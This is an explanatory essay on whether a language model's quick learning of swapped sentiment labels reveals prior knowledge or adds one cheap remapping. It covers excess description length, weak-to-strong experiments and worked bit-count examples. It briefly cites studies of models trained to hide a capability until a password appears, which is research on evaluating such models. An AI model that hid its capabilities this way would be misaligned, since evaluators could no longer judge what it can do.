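# Why contradicting a prior can be a cheap transformation of existing knowledge

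## The inference in dispute: from fast learning to prior knowledge

Contradicting a language model's prior means training or prompting it toward answers that disagree with those it would otherwise give. In the usual example, a model that rates film reviews correctly is given reviews with the labels swapped, so that good reviews are labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". Some large models learn the reversal from a few dozen examples, but it isn't obvious what that speed is evidence of.

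Large language models acquire most of their abilities in *pretraining*, a long first phase in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Fine-tuning* trains the network further on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) toward a particular task. *In-context learning* leaves the weights unchanged. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, each an input with its answer, and the model continues the pattern on a new input. A model's *prior* is whatever it tends to answer before the training or the prompt under study. The *target* is the rule that links inputs to answers in the examples, and a *contradicting target* gives answers that disagree with the prior.

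*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on a task. *Elicitation* brings out a capability the model already had but did not readily show, while *teaching* gives it a capability it lacked. The score before training can't separate the two, because a model may fail the task whether the capability is latent or absent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a similar line between making accessible behaviours more likely and enlarging the set of behaviours within reach. It treats this distinction as more important than the familiar one between learning from example answers and learning from rewards. The distinction also matters in practice because, as *Bits That Count* notes, a model that has a dangerous skill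 and lacks only the right prompt poses a very different risk from a model without the skill.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines two terms that help specify what a model "knows". A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The definition is less helpful for reversed film reviews, because a prompt such as "rate this review, then give the opposite answer" supplies the reversal but leaves the harder part, reading the review, to the model.

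### Weak-to-strong experiments

Weak-to-strong experiments run straight into this difficulty. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced them at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experimenters fine-tune a small model on correct answers and have it label a fresh set of examples. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Then they fine-tune the large model separately on correct answers, to find the ceiling it can reach with good supervision. From the three accuracies they compute the performance gap recovered:

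PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well after training on weak labels as it would after training on correct ones. On 22 language classification datasets, including sentiment, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward model (a model that predicts which reply people will prefer), students usually recovered only about a tenth.

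Burns and colleagues suggest that the gain came from prior knowledge. They expect a strong pretrained model to represent the relevant tasks well already, so the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Some of their results are consistent with this. Larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they were trained to reproduce all of them. On many of the seven language tasks tested, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning.

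But Burns and colleagues also flag what they call pretraining leakage. The pretraining text contains human-level performance on many of these tasks, at least indirectly, so the capabilities may have been unusually easy to bring out. One of their checks avoids this problem by using images instead of text. They had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise models pretrained without classification labels, and these models were still much more accurate than AlexNet.

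Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine what pretraining contributes to the student's advantage. They took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and trained each to judge whether replies were helpful or harmless, using labels from a much smaller supervisor. The earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, essentially failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and the improvement eventually levelled off. Since the experiment trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, the features behind the gain must have come from pretraining. This is good evidence of elicitation in this set-up, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning that can change the whole network.

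A single gain can also be partly taught and partly elicited. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a simple network in which the student learns an easy, task-specific feature from its teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher never learned. In another of their models, pretraining plays no part. Teacher and student are both linear regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct for this and become more accurate than the teacher. So outperforming the teacher is not enough to show that the student knew anything beforehand.

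### Film reviews with the labels swapped

One way to guard against leakage is to choose a target that is unlikely to appear in the pretraining text. Reversed sentiment seems ideal because the web has many film reviews with ratings attached, but few rave reviews marked "negative".

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested the example using in-context learning. One of their datasets was SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. They put 16 examples of each class into the prompt. In the most extreme condition, they swapped all the labels (a *label flip*), so that every "positive" became "negative" and vice versa.

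Wei and colleagues graded answers against the ordinary labels, so successful flipping produces a low score. A model that is right 80% of the time on ordinary reviews scores 20% if it reverses every answer. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) grades against the swapped labels instead, which is more natural when the reversed task is the target. A model that always gives the swapped label then scores 100%. Graded this way, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, averaged 9.7% across Wei and colleagues' two-way tasks when the prompt held ordinary examples and 77.5% when it held swapped ones.

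To apply the example to fine-tuning, suppose a model rates 95 reviews in 100 correctly and scores 5% on the reversed task before any training on it. That 5% looks like a clean baseline. A model with a middling score on an ordinary benchmark might already be close to solving the task, but this model gets almost every answer wrong. If it scores 95% after training, the whole 90-point rise seems to be due to the training.

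### Two inferences and the step they leave out

Inferring from the speed of that rise that the model already knew what it learned requires assuming that nothing else would have made the learning fast. The inference has respectable support. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information, in many cases from one example, can unlock much of a model's maximum performance when the capability is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), where fine-tuning taught a model to pair medical terms with their identifiers, the model learned 100% of the terms for which it had latent knowledge and 60% of the others, and it learned the former faster. However, the medical result supports the converse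 of the inference, that prior knowledge makes learning fast.

Someone else might infer that if a model's answers contradict its prior, it must have learned something new. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) come close to this inference in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They separate task recognition, in which examples indicate which familiar task the model faces, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. To isolate task learning, they replace the usual labels with numbers, letters or symbols, drawing a new one-to-one function φ from labels to symbols for each prompt. Because pretraining never contained these pairings, they take success as a measure of task learning. Their labels are arbitrary and don't contradict the prior as flipped labels do, but the same reasoning is easily applied to flipped labels. They concede that the model may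 be mapping the pattern back to concepts from pretraining, which would to some extent be an advanced form of task recognition.

The function φ deserves more attention than it gets in either line of reasoning. Write *f* for the model's *base competence*, here its ability to rate reviews in the ordinary way, so that f(x) is its rating of review x. Write *T* for the rule that turns "positive" into "negative" and "negative" into "positive". If f is accurate, the reversed task is then, near enough,

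target(x) = T(f(x))

T is a *remapping*, a fixed rule applied to the inputs or outputs of a competence. The label flip is the simplest remapping. T contains nothing about films, acting or irony, because f handles everything difficult about reading a review.

The 5% starting score made the task look like a good control, but it is strong evidence that the model already had f. A model with no grasp of sentiment would guess and score about 50%. To score 5%, a model has to tell good reviews from bad ones as well as a model that scores 95%. The low score does rule out that the model was already applying T.

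Fast learning suggests only that little had to change in the model. If f was already in place, little did have to change, even if the model had never performed or stored the reversed task. The number of changed answers doesn't measure what the model learned either. The flip changes nearly all of them, but it does so by a single rule, which makes it a *systematic* contradiction of the prior. Labelling each review by coin toss would be an *unsystematic* contradiction. It would change only about half the answers, but no short T would produce those labels, so the model would have to memorise them. Counting contradicted answers therefore can't show whether training produced a *novel competence*, an ability that no short remapping of existing competences supplies.

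Yao and colleagues use much the same arrangement in their mathematical model, though they do not discuss label flips. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most but does not determine which end of it is positive. The weak labels then determine the sign. The symmetry is exact for a linear classifier on frozen features. If its weights start at zero and every training label is swapped, standard training produces the same weights with their signs reversed, after the same number of examples.

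The same thing could mislead a weak-to-strong experiment. Suppose a supervisor scores 70% on reversed sentiment and its student goes from 5% to 95%, which is also the ceiling, so PGR is 1. The student could have improved this much by learning only to reverse its answers, which a fair number of labels can teach even if only 70% of them are correct. An experimenter who read the initial 5% as ignorance would instead conclude that the student had acquired a skill its supervisor only partly had.

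None of this proves that T is easy for a real network. "Swap the answers" is a short instruction in English, but a language model answers in words whose ordinary meanings conflict with the swapped labels. A linear classifier that starts from zero has no such conflict. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given swapped examples matched the swapped labels on 51.6% of reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about as often as guessing would. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to learn flipped labels on financial news than to adopt a persona.

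That leaves three positions. The first is that learning the reversed task from a handful of examples shows that the model already had that task available. The second is that the model kept its old competence f and added one easily learned step, T, so its success shows that it already knew sentiment, but not that it already knew the reversed task. The third is that overriding a prior is hard, and that a model that does so has shown a distinct ability.

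## The view that quick learning reveals an existing capability

The best argument for taking quick learning as a sign of prior knowledge is that a handful of labels carries far less information than a model needs to tell good reviews from bad ones, in all the ways people write them. So if a model does this well after training on a handful of examples, most of what it uses must have been there before that training. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside, and counting bits makes it exact.

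A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gives probability p to the correct answer, the *surprise* of that answer is −log₂ p bits. The surprise is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, and 0 bits when p is 1. Standard fine-tuning already computes this number as the loss it minimizes, so an experimenter can count bits from ordinary training logs.

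### Paying for labels one at a time

Donoway and colleagues build their measure on *prequential coding*, a method from the 1980s that scores a predictor on each observation before the predictor learns from it. In their explanation, Alice has a set of, say, film reviews with labels, and Bob has only the reviews. Both have identical copies of the starting model and have agreed exactly how to train it. They run the model on the first review. Alice then sends Bob the label in a code that uses shorter messages for labels the model gives higher probability, so the length of her message in bits equals the label's surprise. Both train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and go on to the next review. After the last label, Bob has the same trained model as Alice without her having sent any weights.

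The total length of her messages overstates what the model learned, because some of the content may be noise that no amount of training could predict. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the final model would still need for the same number of new examples. The remainder is the *excess description length*, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

The term ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on fresh examples. Only the first pass through the data counts toward the sum. If Alice and Bob train on the same labels again, Alice sends nothing more, but L_test may fall, which raises EDL.

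Suppose two models learn the same yes/no task from eight examples, with these (invented) losses in bits:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

After a few more passes, both reach a test loss of 0.1 bits, or a probability of about 93% on the correct answer. Eight new labels would then take 0.8 bits to encode with either model, so EDL is 2.2 bits for A and 5.4 bits for B. Both models started at chance and ended equally good, so comparing their scores would show no difference. The difference in EDL suggests that B had to get much more of its skill from the labels.

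It only suggests this, because EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. B could be the same model as A, trained with a learning rate ten times smaller so that each label changed it less. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, since procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they advise holding the procedure fixed in any comparison. But it makes prior knowledge harder to infer, because a high EDL can result from ignorance or just from training that changes the model little with each label. A low EDL is better evidence, provided that the final model is accurate, because Alice can't have sent much.

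The bit count also omits the reviews themselves, which Bob is given. A page of text holds far more bits than its label, and how a labelled review changes the weights depends on the text too. A handful of reviews is still far too little to learn English from, so the argument holds, but it's weaker than the bit count makes it look.

### When a few bits are enough

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models, simplified cases solvable by hand, to show what EDL measures. In the simplest, coin tosses decide the labels. Each label takes 1 bit to encode, and each new label still takes 1 bit with the trained model, so EDL is zero however thoroughly the model memorises the training set. EDL therefore excludes anything that doesn't carry over to new examples. They report that in experiments on real models, EDL dropped to near zero when they shuffled the labels at random.

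The zero in the toy model depends on starting near even odds, and a model with a firm prior doesn't start there. If it assigns 95% probability to the ordinary rating of every review, its loss on coin-toss labels starts at about 2.2 bits per label. It can reduce that to 1 bit by learning to predict even odds. This reduction carries over to new reviews, so EDL is positive even though the labels follow no rule. An experimenter who contradicts a strong prior therefore can't treat every positive EDL as a sign that the model learned the target.

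Another toy model explains how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose the model has m equally plausible candidate rules for a task. An example that fits only one rule removes all log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 3 bits if there were eight candidates. Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. They illustrate it with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses, depending on the task. One worked example shows the model which kind of response to give, without having to teach it addition.

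The paper overstates the point when it claims that the mutual information between a label and the rule can reach log₂ m bits even when the label has low entropy. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes/no label gives at most 1 bit on average. A particular label can give 3 bits, but only if seven of the eight rules predicted the other answer. If each label instead halves the list, three labels pick out one rule from eight, and ten pick out one from about a thousand. This is still very fast, and it is fast enough for the argument.

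This is probably the view's best explanation of reversed film reviews. If reversed sentiment is on the model's list of candidates, a few labels will select it. But the toy model starts with a complete list, so it can't show whether the language model had already stored that rule or built it on the spot from ordinary sentiment and a swap.

For teaching, Donoway and colleagues borrow the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to get every coupon in a set. A task consists of K separate concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and the model can handle a concept only after meeting it. If knowing a concept saves 1 bit, the expected EDL per example after n examples is approximately

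EDL/n = (K/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, peaks at 0.3 bits after roughly 179, and falls to 0.1 bits after 1,000. It starts low even though the first labels are the most surprising, because a model that has seen 10 of the 100 concepts would find the next 10 labels almost as surprising, which leaves little excess to count. Seeing all 100 concepts takes about 519 examples on average. In elicitation, by contrast, the first few examples should produce most of the improvement, later ones should add less and less, and EDL per example should fall as the dataset grows.

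An experimenter can misread the curve if the model also has to learn a format, such as beginning every reply with "The answer is". Models learn formats quickly, so EDL per example can dip early, as in elicitation, before rising as the model learns the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or normalising the outputs. Neither remedy suits swapped film labels. The swap is in the answer words, so scoring only those words leaves it in. Normalising the labels, so that "negative" counts as "positive", removes the swap entirely and leaves the model with nothing to learn.

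### Measurements on real models

A task may take few bits to learn because it is easy, so comparisons between tasks are weak evidence about prior knowledge. The best evidence for the view is an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues changed what the model knew beforehand. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a target task that drew on the skill. Pre-teaching cut the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. It also made EDL per example fall instead of rise; they associate a fall with elicitation and a rise with teaching. Because the experimenters had taught the skill themselves, they knew the model had it.

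This is strong evidence that prior knowledge can cause the low bit count. But the skill taught first was related to the target and not necessarily identical to it, so knowing ordinary sentiment might be enough prior knowledge for reversed film reviews.

The two trends seem fairly general. Donoway and colleagues report them on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

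An experimenter can restrict which parameters training changes instead of counting the bits in the labels, as *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does. The paper reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovers up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovers 95%. Across model sizes and families, the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered fits a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

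At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is about two sentences of plain text, far too little to hold a working knowledge of English. Ten thousand parameters hold up to 20,000 bytes, which is enough for a fair amount of new material. The argument from quantity is therefore strongest for the first half of the gap. But format may also matter most there, since a pretrained model can lose many points just by answering in the wrong form.

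Donoway and colleagues also relate EDL to the number of parameters available for storing what the model learns. Many experimenters fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter that has to absorb too much information performs worse than fine-tuning the whole network. This happened above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is of the same order of magnitude as this limit, while the elicitation threshold is 20 to 200 times below it.

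The direction of this result is odd, though. If elicitation needs so little information, we would expect a small adapter to be enough, yet the adapter runs into trouble at a much lower density. Donoway and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of learning have different information requirements, but they leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open. Until someone explains it, the thresholds may help distinguish the two kinds of learning, but they don't add much to the argument from quantity.

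A newer measurement suggests an even looser link between bits and prior knowledge. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compress the adapter after training, load it back into the frozen model and look for the smallest file that keeps 90% of the gain. They express the file's size in bits per number in the original adapter. The same mathematics data required 0.41 bits on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the related mathematics model. The mathematics model should have needed fewer bits if they measured only missing knowledge.

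That comparison isn't decisive. The file has to preserve most of the gain each model made, and a model that is already good at mathematics may gain through finer adjustments that are harder to compress. The result also depends on the compression method. David and colleagues found that file size closely tracked how far they could scale the adapter down before its effect faded, which may have little to do with what the model already knew. Bit counts from different models are therefore hard to compare. Pre-teaching avoids this problem because it changes what one model knows without changing its architecture.

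### What a model can reach on a finite budget

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost no behaviour is impossible for it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, with finite budgets for sampling, search and training, and without moving too far from the original model. They count post-training as elicitation if it works within this set and as creation if it enlarges the set.

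Some accessible behaviours lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling produces them reliably. Others lie in "tails" and turn up only after many attempts. Behaviours such as multi-step tool use lie behind a "barrier", because the model has to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps before it succeeds. Training can't amplify behaviours that the original model gives zero probability without new information.

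Li and Liu use a standard result to explain how elicitation can produce a large jump in score. Suppose training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. For an input x, the best the model can do is to give each answer y the probability

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the old odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. Take a rave review that the model originally labels "positive" with 95% probability and "negative" with 5%. The odds are 19 to 1 against "negative", and a reward difference of about 5.9β makes them 19 to 1 in favour. A modest push, applied to every review, would turn a score of 5% on the reversed task into 95%, and it would only reweight answers that the model already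 gave some of the time.

According to Li and Liu, the key evidence for a tail behaviour is whether the original model produces it when given more attempts. This test is far too easy to pass when a question has only two possible answers. In 20 attempts at the rave review, the model would have about a 64% chance of saying "negative" at least once. The swapped label therefore counts as accessible, but so does every other labelling, including one chosen by coin flips.

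A stricter test would require the model to reverse its answers consistently. With ordinary sampling, the chance that it does so on ten reviews in a row is about one in ten trillion, yet a single line of instruction might make it do so almost every time. So whether the reversed task is within reach depends on what counts as a "behaviour", one answer or a policy, and on whether the budget includes a better prompt. Li and Liu accept this kind of relativity. They present accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single way to estimate it, and say that it depends on the model, the decoding method, the evaluation and the computing budget.

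Including training in the budget creates a further problem for inferring an existing capability from quick learning. If a behaviour counts as accessible because a little training produces it, then any quickly learned behaviour is accessible by definition, and the speed of learning gives no further evidence of what the model could do before training.

EDL is a clearer indicator. The loss on each of the first swapped labels is more than 1 bit, because the model was confident of the opposite label. If a few of these labels are enough for the model to learn the swap, the loss then falls quickly, EDL per example declines as the dataset grows, and total EDL stays small relative to a 90-point rise in accuracy. Donoway and colleagues associate this pattern with elicitation.

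The score near 0% is compatible with an existing capability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests elicitation techniques on models deliberately trained to hide a capability until a password appears in the prompt. Such a model can score badly while having the capability being tested. But there the experimenters know that the capability existed in that form, because they hid it. Nobody hid reversed sentiment, so a similar score doesn't show that it already existed in that form.

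A defender of the view can reply that a model should count as having a capability if one instruction is enough to elicit it. This is a sensible standard for safety evaluations, since anyone who wants a model to do something harmful can type the instruction too. By that standard, a model that reverses its ratings on request already had the capability to do the reversed task. However, the standard also includes any task the model could assemble from its existing skills after a short description. Quick learning may well be good evidence of capability in this broad sense, but it doesn't show whether the model had the reversed task ready-made.

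Donoway and colleagues write that EDL measures predictive compression, and that a model may get better at predicting labels through understanding, pattern matching or exploiting statistical regularities. They don't claim to settle whether quick learning reveals an existing capability. One model might have picked up reversed ratings during pretraining, perhaps from a forum where people rate films sarcastically, and kept them as a separate skill. Another might rate each review in the ordinary way and swap the answer at the last step. If the two models give the same probabilities to the same labels throughout training and testing, their EDL is identical.

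## The view that a contradicting target is old knowledge plus one cheap step

The model rates each review in the ordinary way and swaps the answer at the last step. Someone who already had the original model, f, would need only a description of the swap to reproduce this one. On this view, a target's novelty depends on how long its description is for someone who already has f, and for a label flip that description is very short.

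### How long the description is

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given result. Write C(T) for the shortest program that carries out the remapping T, and C(target | f) for the shortest program that carries out the target when it can call f whenever it likes. Then

C(target | f) ≤ C(T) + c

This holds because we can prefix the shortest program for T with an instruction to run f on the review and pass the result to T. The constant c is the length of that instruction, which doesn't depend on the number of reviews or on how hard f was to learn. This only matters if T is short, because with no limit on T's length, any skill would count as a remapping of some older one.

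A real model doesn't come with f as a separate program. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's complexity relative to the whole model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model's weights. Any program that gets 95% on ordinary ratings will get 95% on reversed ratings if we append the swap, and the same works in the other direction. So the two tasks differ in complexity by at most C(T) + c, whatever the model. If the model knows nothing about sentiment, both tasks need long programs, because the swap is short only as an addition to f.

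Reaching f can itself require a long program. No procedure can compute these shortest lengths, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build working programs and record their sizes, which gives upper bounds. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to bring Olmo3-32B, a pretrained model, to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems. But the scores of a smaller pretrained model, SmolLM3, stopped improving on the same problems only at programs of about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. If a model needed a program as long as SmolLM3's to reach its knowledge of sentiment, we would learn little about the flip from how long the model took to learn reversed reviews, because nearly all of that time would go to reaching f.

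The argument is weakest at the constant c, which depends on the programming language. A line of Python that swaps two words takes a few hundred bits. A flip takes 1 bit only if the sender and receiver have agreed on a list of two possible rules and use the bit to pick one. For a neural network, the closest equivalent to that list is the set of rules its architecture and pretraining make easy to reach, and we can't infer that set from the length of an English sentence or a Python program.

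### One-off costs and recurring costs

We can still compare large bit counts with small ones despite this problem, because c stays the same as the data grow. Suppose a task has K possible labels and the remapping is a permutation, which gives each old label a different new one. There are K! permutations, so picking one from the full list takes log₂(K!) bits. That is 1 bit for two labels and 21.8 bits for ten.

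Now suppose someone relabels 1,000 ten-class examples by drawing each new label at random. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, show that a typical dataset like this has a complexity of about N log₂ K bits, for N examples and K classes. That comes to 1,000 × 3.32, or about 3,322 bits. Having f doesn't help, because the labels were drawn without regard to it. With 10,000 examples, the random labels would take about 33,220 bits to describe, while the permutation would still take 21.8.

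Describing the random labels takes about 150 times as much information as describing the permutation. This holds even if the permutation moves every class and so contradicts all of f's answers, while the random labels agree with f on about a tenth of the examples by chance.

Achille and colleagues describe random labels as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task. Once a learner has captured whatever structure the data contain, it can reduce its loss further only by memorising, and each bit it memorises saves just one bit of loss. Learning a permutation of ten labels saves far more loss per bit, because the permutation takes 21.8 bits to specify and saves 3.32 bits on every example the learner sees from then on.

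They also show that the complexity of a large sample settles down to a sum of two parts, the noise in the labels and the complexity of the rule behind them. If the description can use only f's answers, the sum becomes

bits ≈ C(T) + n × H(Y | f(X))

where n is the number of examples and H(Y | f(X)) is the *conditional entropy*, the average number of bits still needed to specify the target label once f's answer is known. The learner pays the first term once and the second on every example. If f gets 5% of reviews wrong, for instance, the second term comes to about 0.29 bits per review. But it comes to exactly the same for ordinary ratings, so the flip adds only to the first term.

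A remapping that takes few bits to describe can take many more to reverse. Merging ten classes into two groups of five takes at most 10 bits in total, but recovering the ten classes from the groups takes 2.3 bits for every example, because a model that has learned only the groups can't tell their members apart. Achille and colleagues make their distance between tasks asymmetric for a similar reason, since it may be easier to learn one task from the solution to another than the reverse. Flips and other permutations are a special case because they take few bits to describe in both directions.

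Bits are not examples, so we still need to ask how much data it takes to identify a permutation. Assume that f is always right, the ten classes are equally common, and the learner knows that it is looking for a permutation. The first label it sees narrows ten possibilities to one, for log₂ 10 bits. The first label from a second class narrows nine to one, and so on. These costs add up to log₂(10!), the same 21.8 bits. Nine classes are enough, because the tenth follows by elimination, and seeing nine takes on average

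10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/2 ≈ 19 random draws

A learner that doesn't know the mapping is one-to-one has to see all ten classes, which takes about 29 draws and 33.2 bits. Both learners face a coupon-collector problem, so their EDL per example could rise at first, as it does in teaching. With ten classes, this rise would last fewer than 20 examples, and an experimenter who looked only at those examples might well mistake a permutation for a new skill.

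### Permuting the output layer

These programs are abstract, and a network might have had no simple way to carry out T. For permutations it has an exact one. A classifier's last layer holds one row of weights for each label. If h(x) stands for everything the earlier layers compute from input x, the layer gives label k the score

zₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exp(zₖ) and dividing by the sum of these terms over all labels. Now move each row, with its bias b, to the position of the label that T assigns to it. The score that belonged to label k now belongs to label T(k). The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so it doesn't change. Every input therefore gets the same probabilities as before, under new names.

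The earlier layers are unchanged. The new classifier is as accurate on the permuted task as the old one was on the ordinary task, and it makes its mistakes on the same inputs with the same confidence. The change does not depend on what the classes are or how hard they were to learn.

In a language model, a usable T needs a condition, such as "when rating reviews in this format", which makes it longer. The model's last layer has a row for each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, and the model uses the same rows for everything it writes. Swapping the rows for "positive" and "negative" would reverse film ratings, but it would also spoil an explanation of how a battery works. T is probably still short compared with f, but this is a guess about what the network can easily represent, and we can't confirm it from the arithmetic above.

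The length of T can't be judged by the number of weights that change. If each row holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, storing ten rearranged rows takes 655,360 bits, but specifying the permutation takes only 21.8. A short T might also be anywhere in the network, not just in the last layer, and only evidence from inside networks can show where. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on the mathematics problems, they got neither short programs nor high accuracy, while other methods gave shorter and better programs.

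### What a confident prior adds to the price

So far the learner has had no bias toward either the flip or the ordinary rule. A model that rates 95% of reviews correctly is strongly biased toward the ordinary rule, which makes a contradicting target seem much harder to learn than a merely unfamiliar one.

A learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule might have two hypotheses about how reviews are labeled. Under the ordinary rule, a review gets its ordinary label with probability 0.95, and under the flip it gets the opposite label with the same probability. The learner starts with odds of 1 to 999 for the flip, then sees a run of flipped labels. Each one is 19 times as probable under the flip as under the ordinary rule (0.95/0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 19.

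| Flipped label | Odds on the flip beforehand | Probability given to the label | Surprise (bits) | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 999 | 5.1% | 4.30 | 4.22 |
| 2nd | 1 to 53 | 6.7% | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| 3rd | 1 to 2.8 | 28.9% | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| 4th | 6.9 to 1 | 83.6% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5th | 130 to 1 | 94.3% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The last column compares the learner with one that was certain of the flip from the start, which would still need 0.07 bits for each label. After four labels the odds are about 130 to 1 in favour of the flip, and the learner has already used almost all the extra bits it will need.

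The total surprise can never exceed 10 bits, however long the sequence. The learner initially gave the flip a probability of 1/1,000, so it gives any sequence of labels at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the flip gives it. Its total surprise is therefore at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, higher than the flip's. If it had started at even odds, the limit would have been the 1 bit we counted earlier for choosing between two rules, so the confident prior adds about 9 bits to the limit for the whole sequence.

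A far more confident prior changes this result only slightly. At odds of one to a million, the limit is 20 bits, and the learner needs only two or three more labels to reach the same confidence. But if the prior is exactly zero, no evidence can raise the probability of the flip. A rule that isn't on the learner's list has a prior of zero, which is one reason the argument works only if T is available and not merely short.

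The example also shows why fast learning depends on f. Suppose the learner judged sentiment poorly, so that each rule predicted its own label with probability 0.6. Each flipped label would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the learner would need 18 of them to favour the flip. A model that reads reviews well has a more confident prior, but it also gets more evidence about the swap from each label.

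Neural networks don't carry around a list of hypotheses with odds attached, so it's worth checking the lesson on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Let m be a fixed score that f gives a review, 3 for a good one and −3 for a bad one. The classifier gives the label "positive" the probability

p = sigmoid(s × m) = 1/(1 + e^(−s × m))

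and training can change only s, which starts at 1. A good review then gets "positive" with probability 95%, much as before. If a good review arrives with the label "negative", the loss is −ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to s is p × m. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

new s = s − 0.1 × 3 × p

Over the first five flipped examples, s falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.45, 0.21, 0.01 and then −0.14. From the fifth example on, s is negative and the classifier favours the swapped label for every review. A bad review labelled "positive" produces exactly the same update as a good review labelled "negative". After 28 examples, the classifier is as confident in the swapped labels as it had been in the ordinary ones.

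If s had started at 0, with no prior either way, it would have turned negative on the first example. If it had started at 2, with a prior of 99.8%, it would have turned negative on the eighth. Greater confidence delays the reversal, but the classifier still has to learn only the sign of one number. Labels chosen by coin toss would have pushed s up and down until it hovered near 0, and this classifier can't memorise them however many times it sees them.

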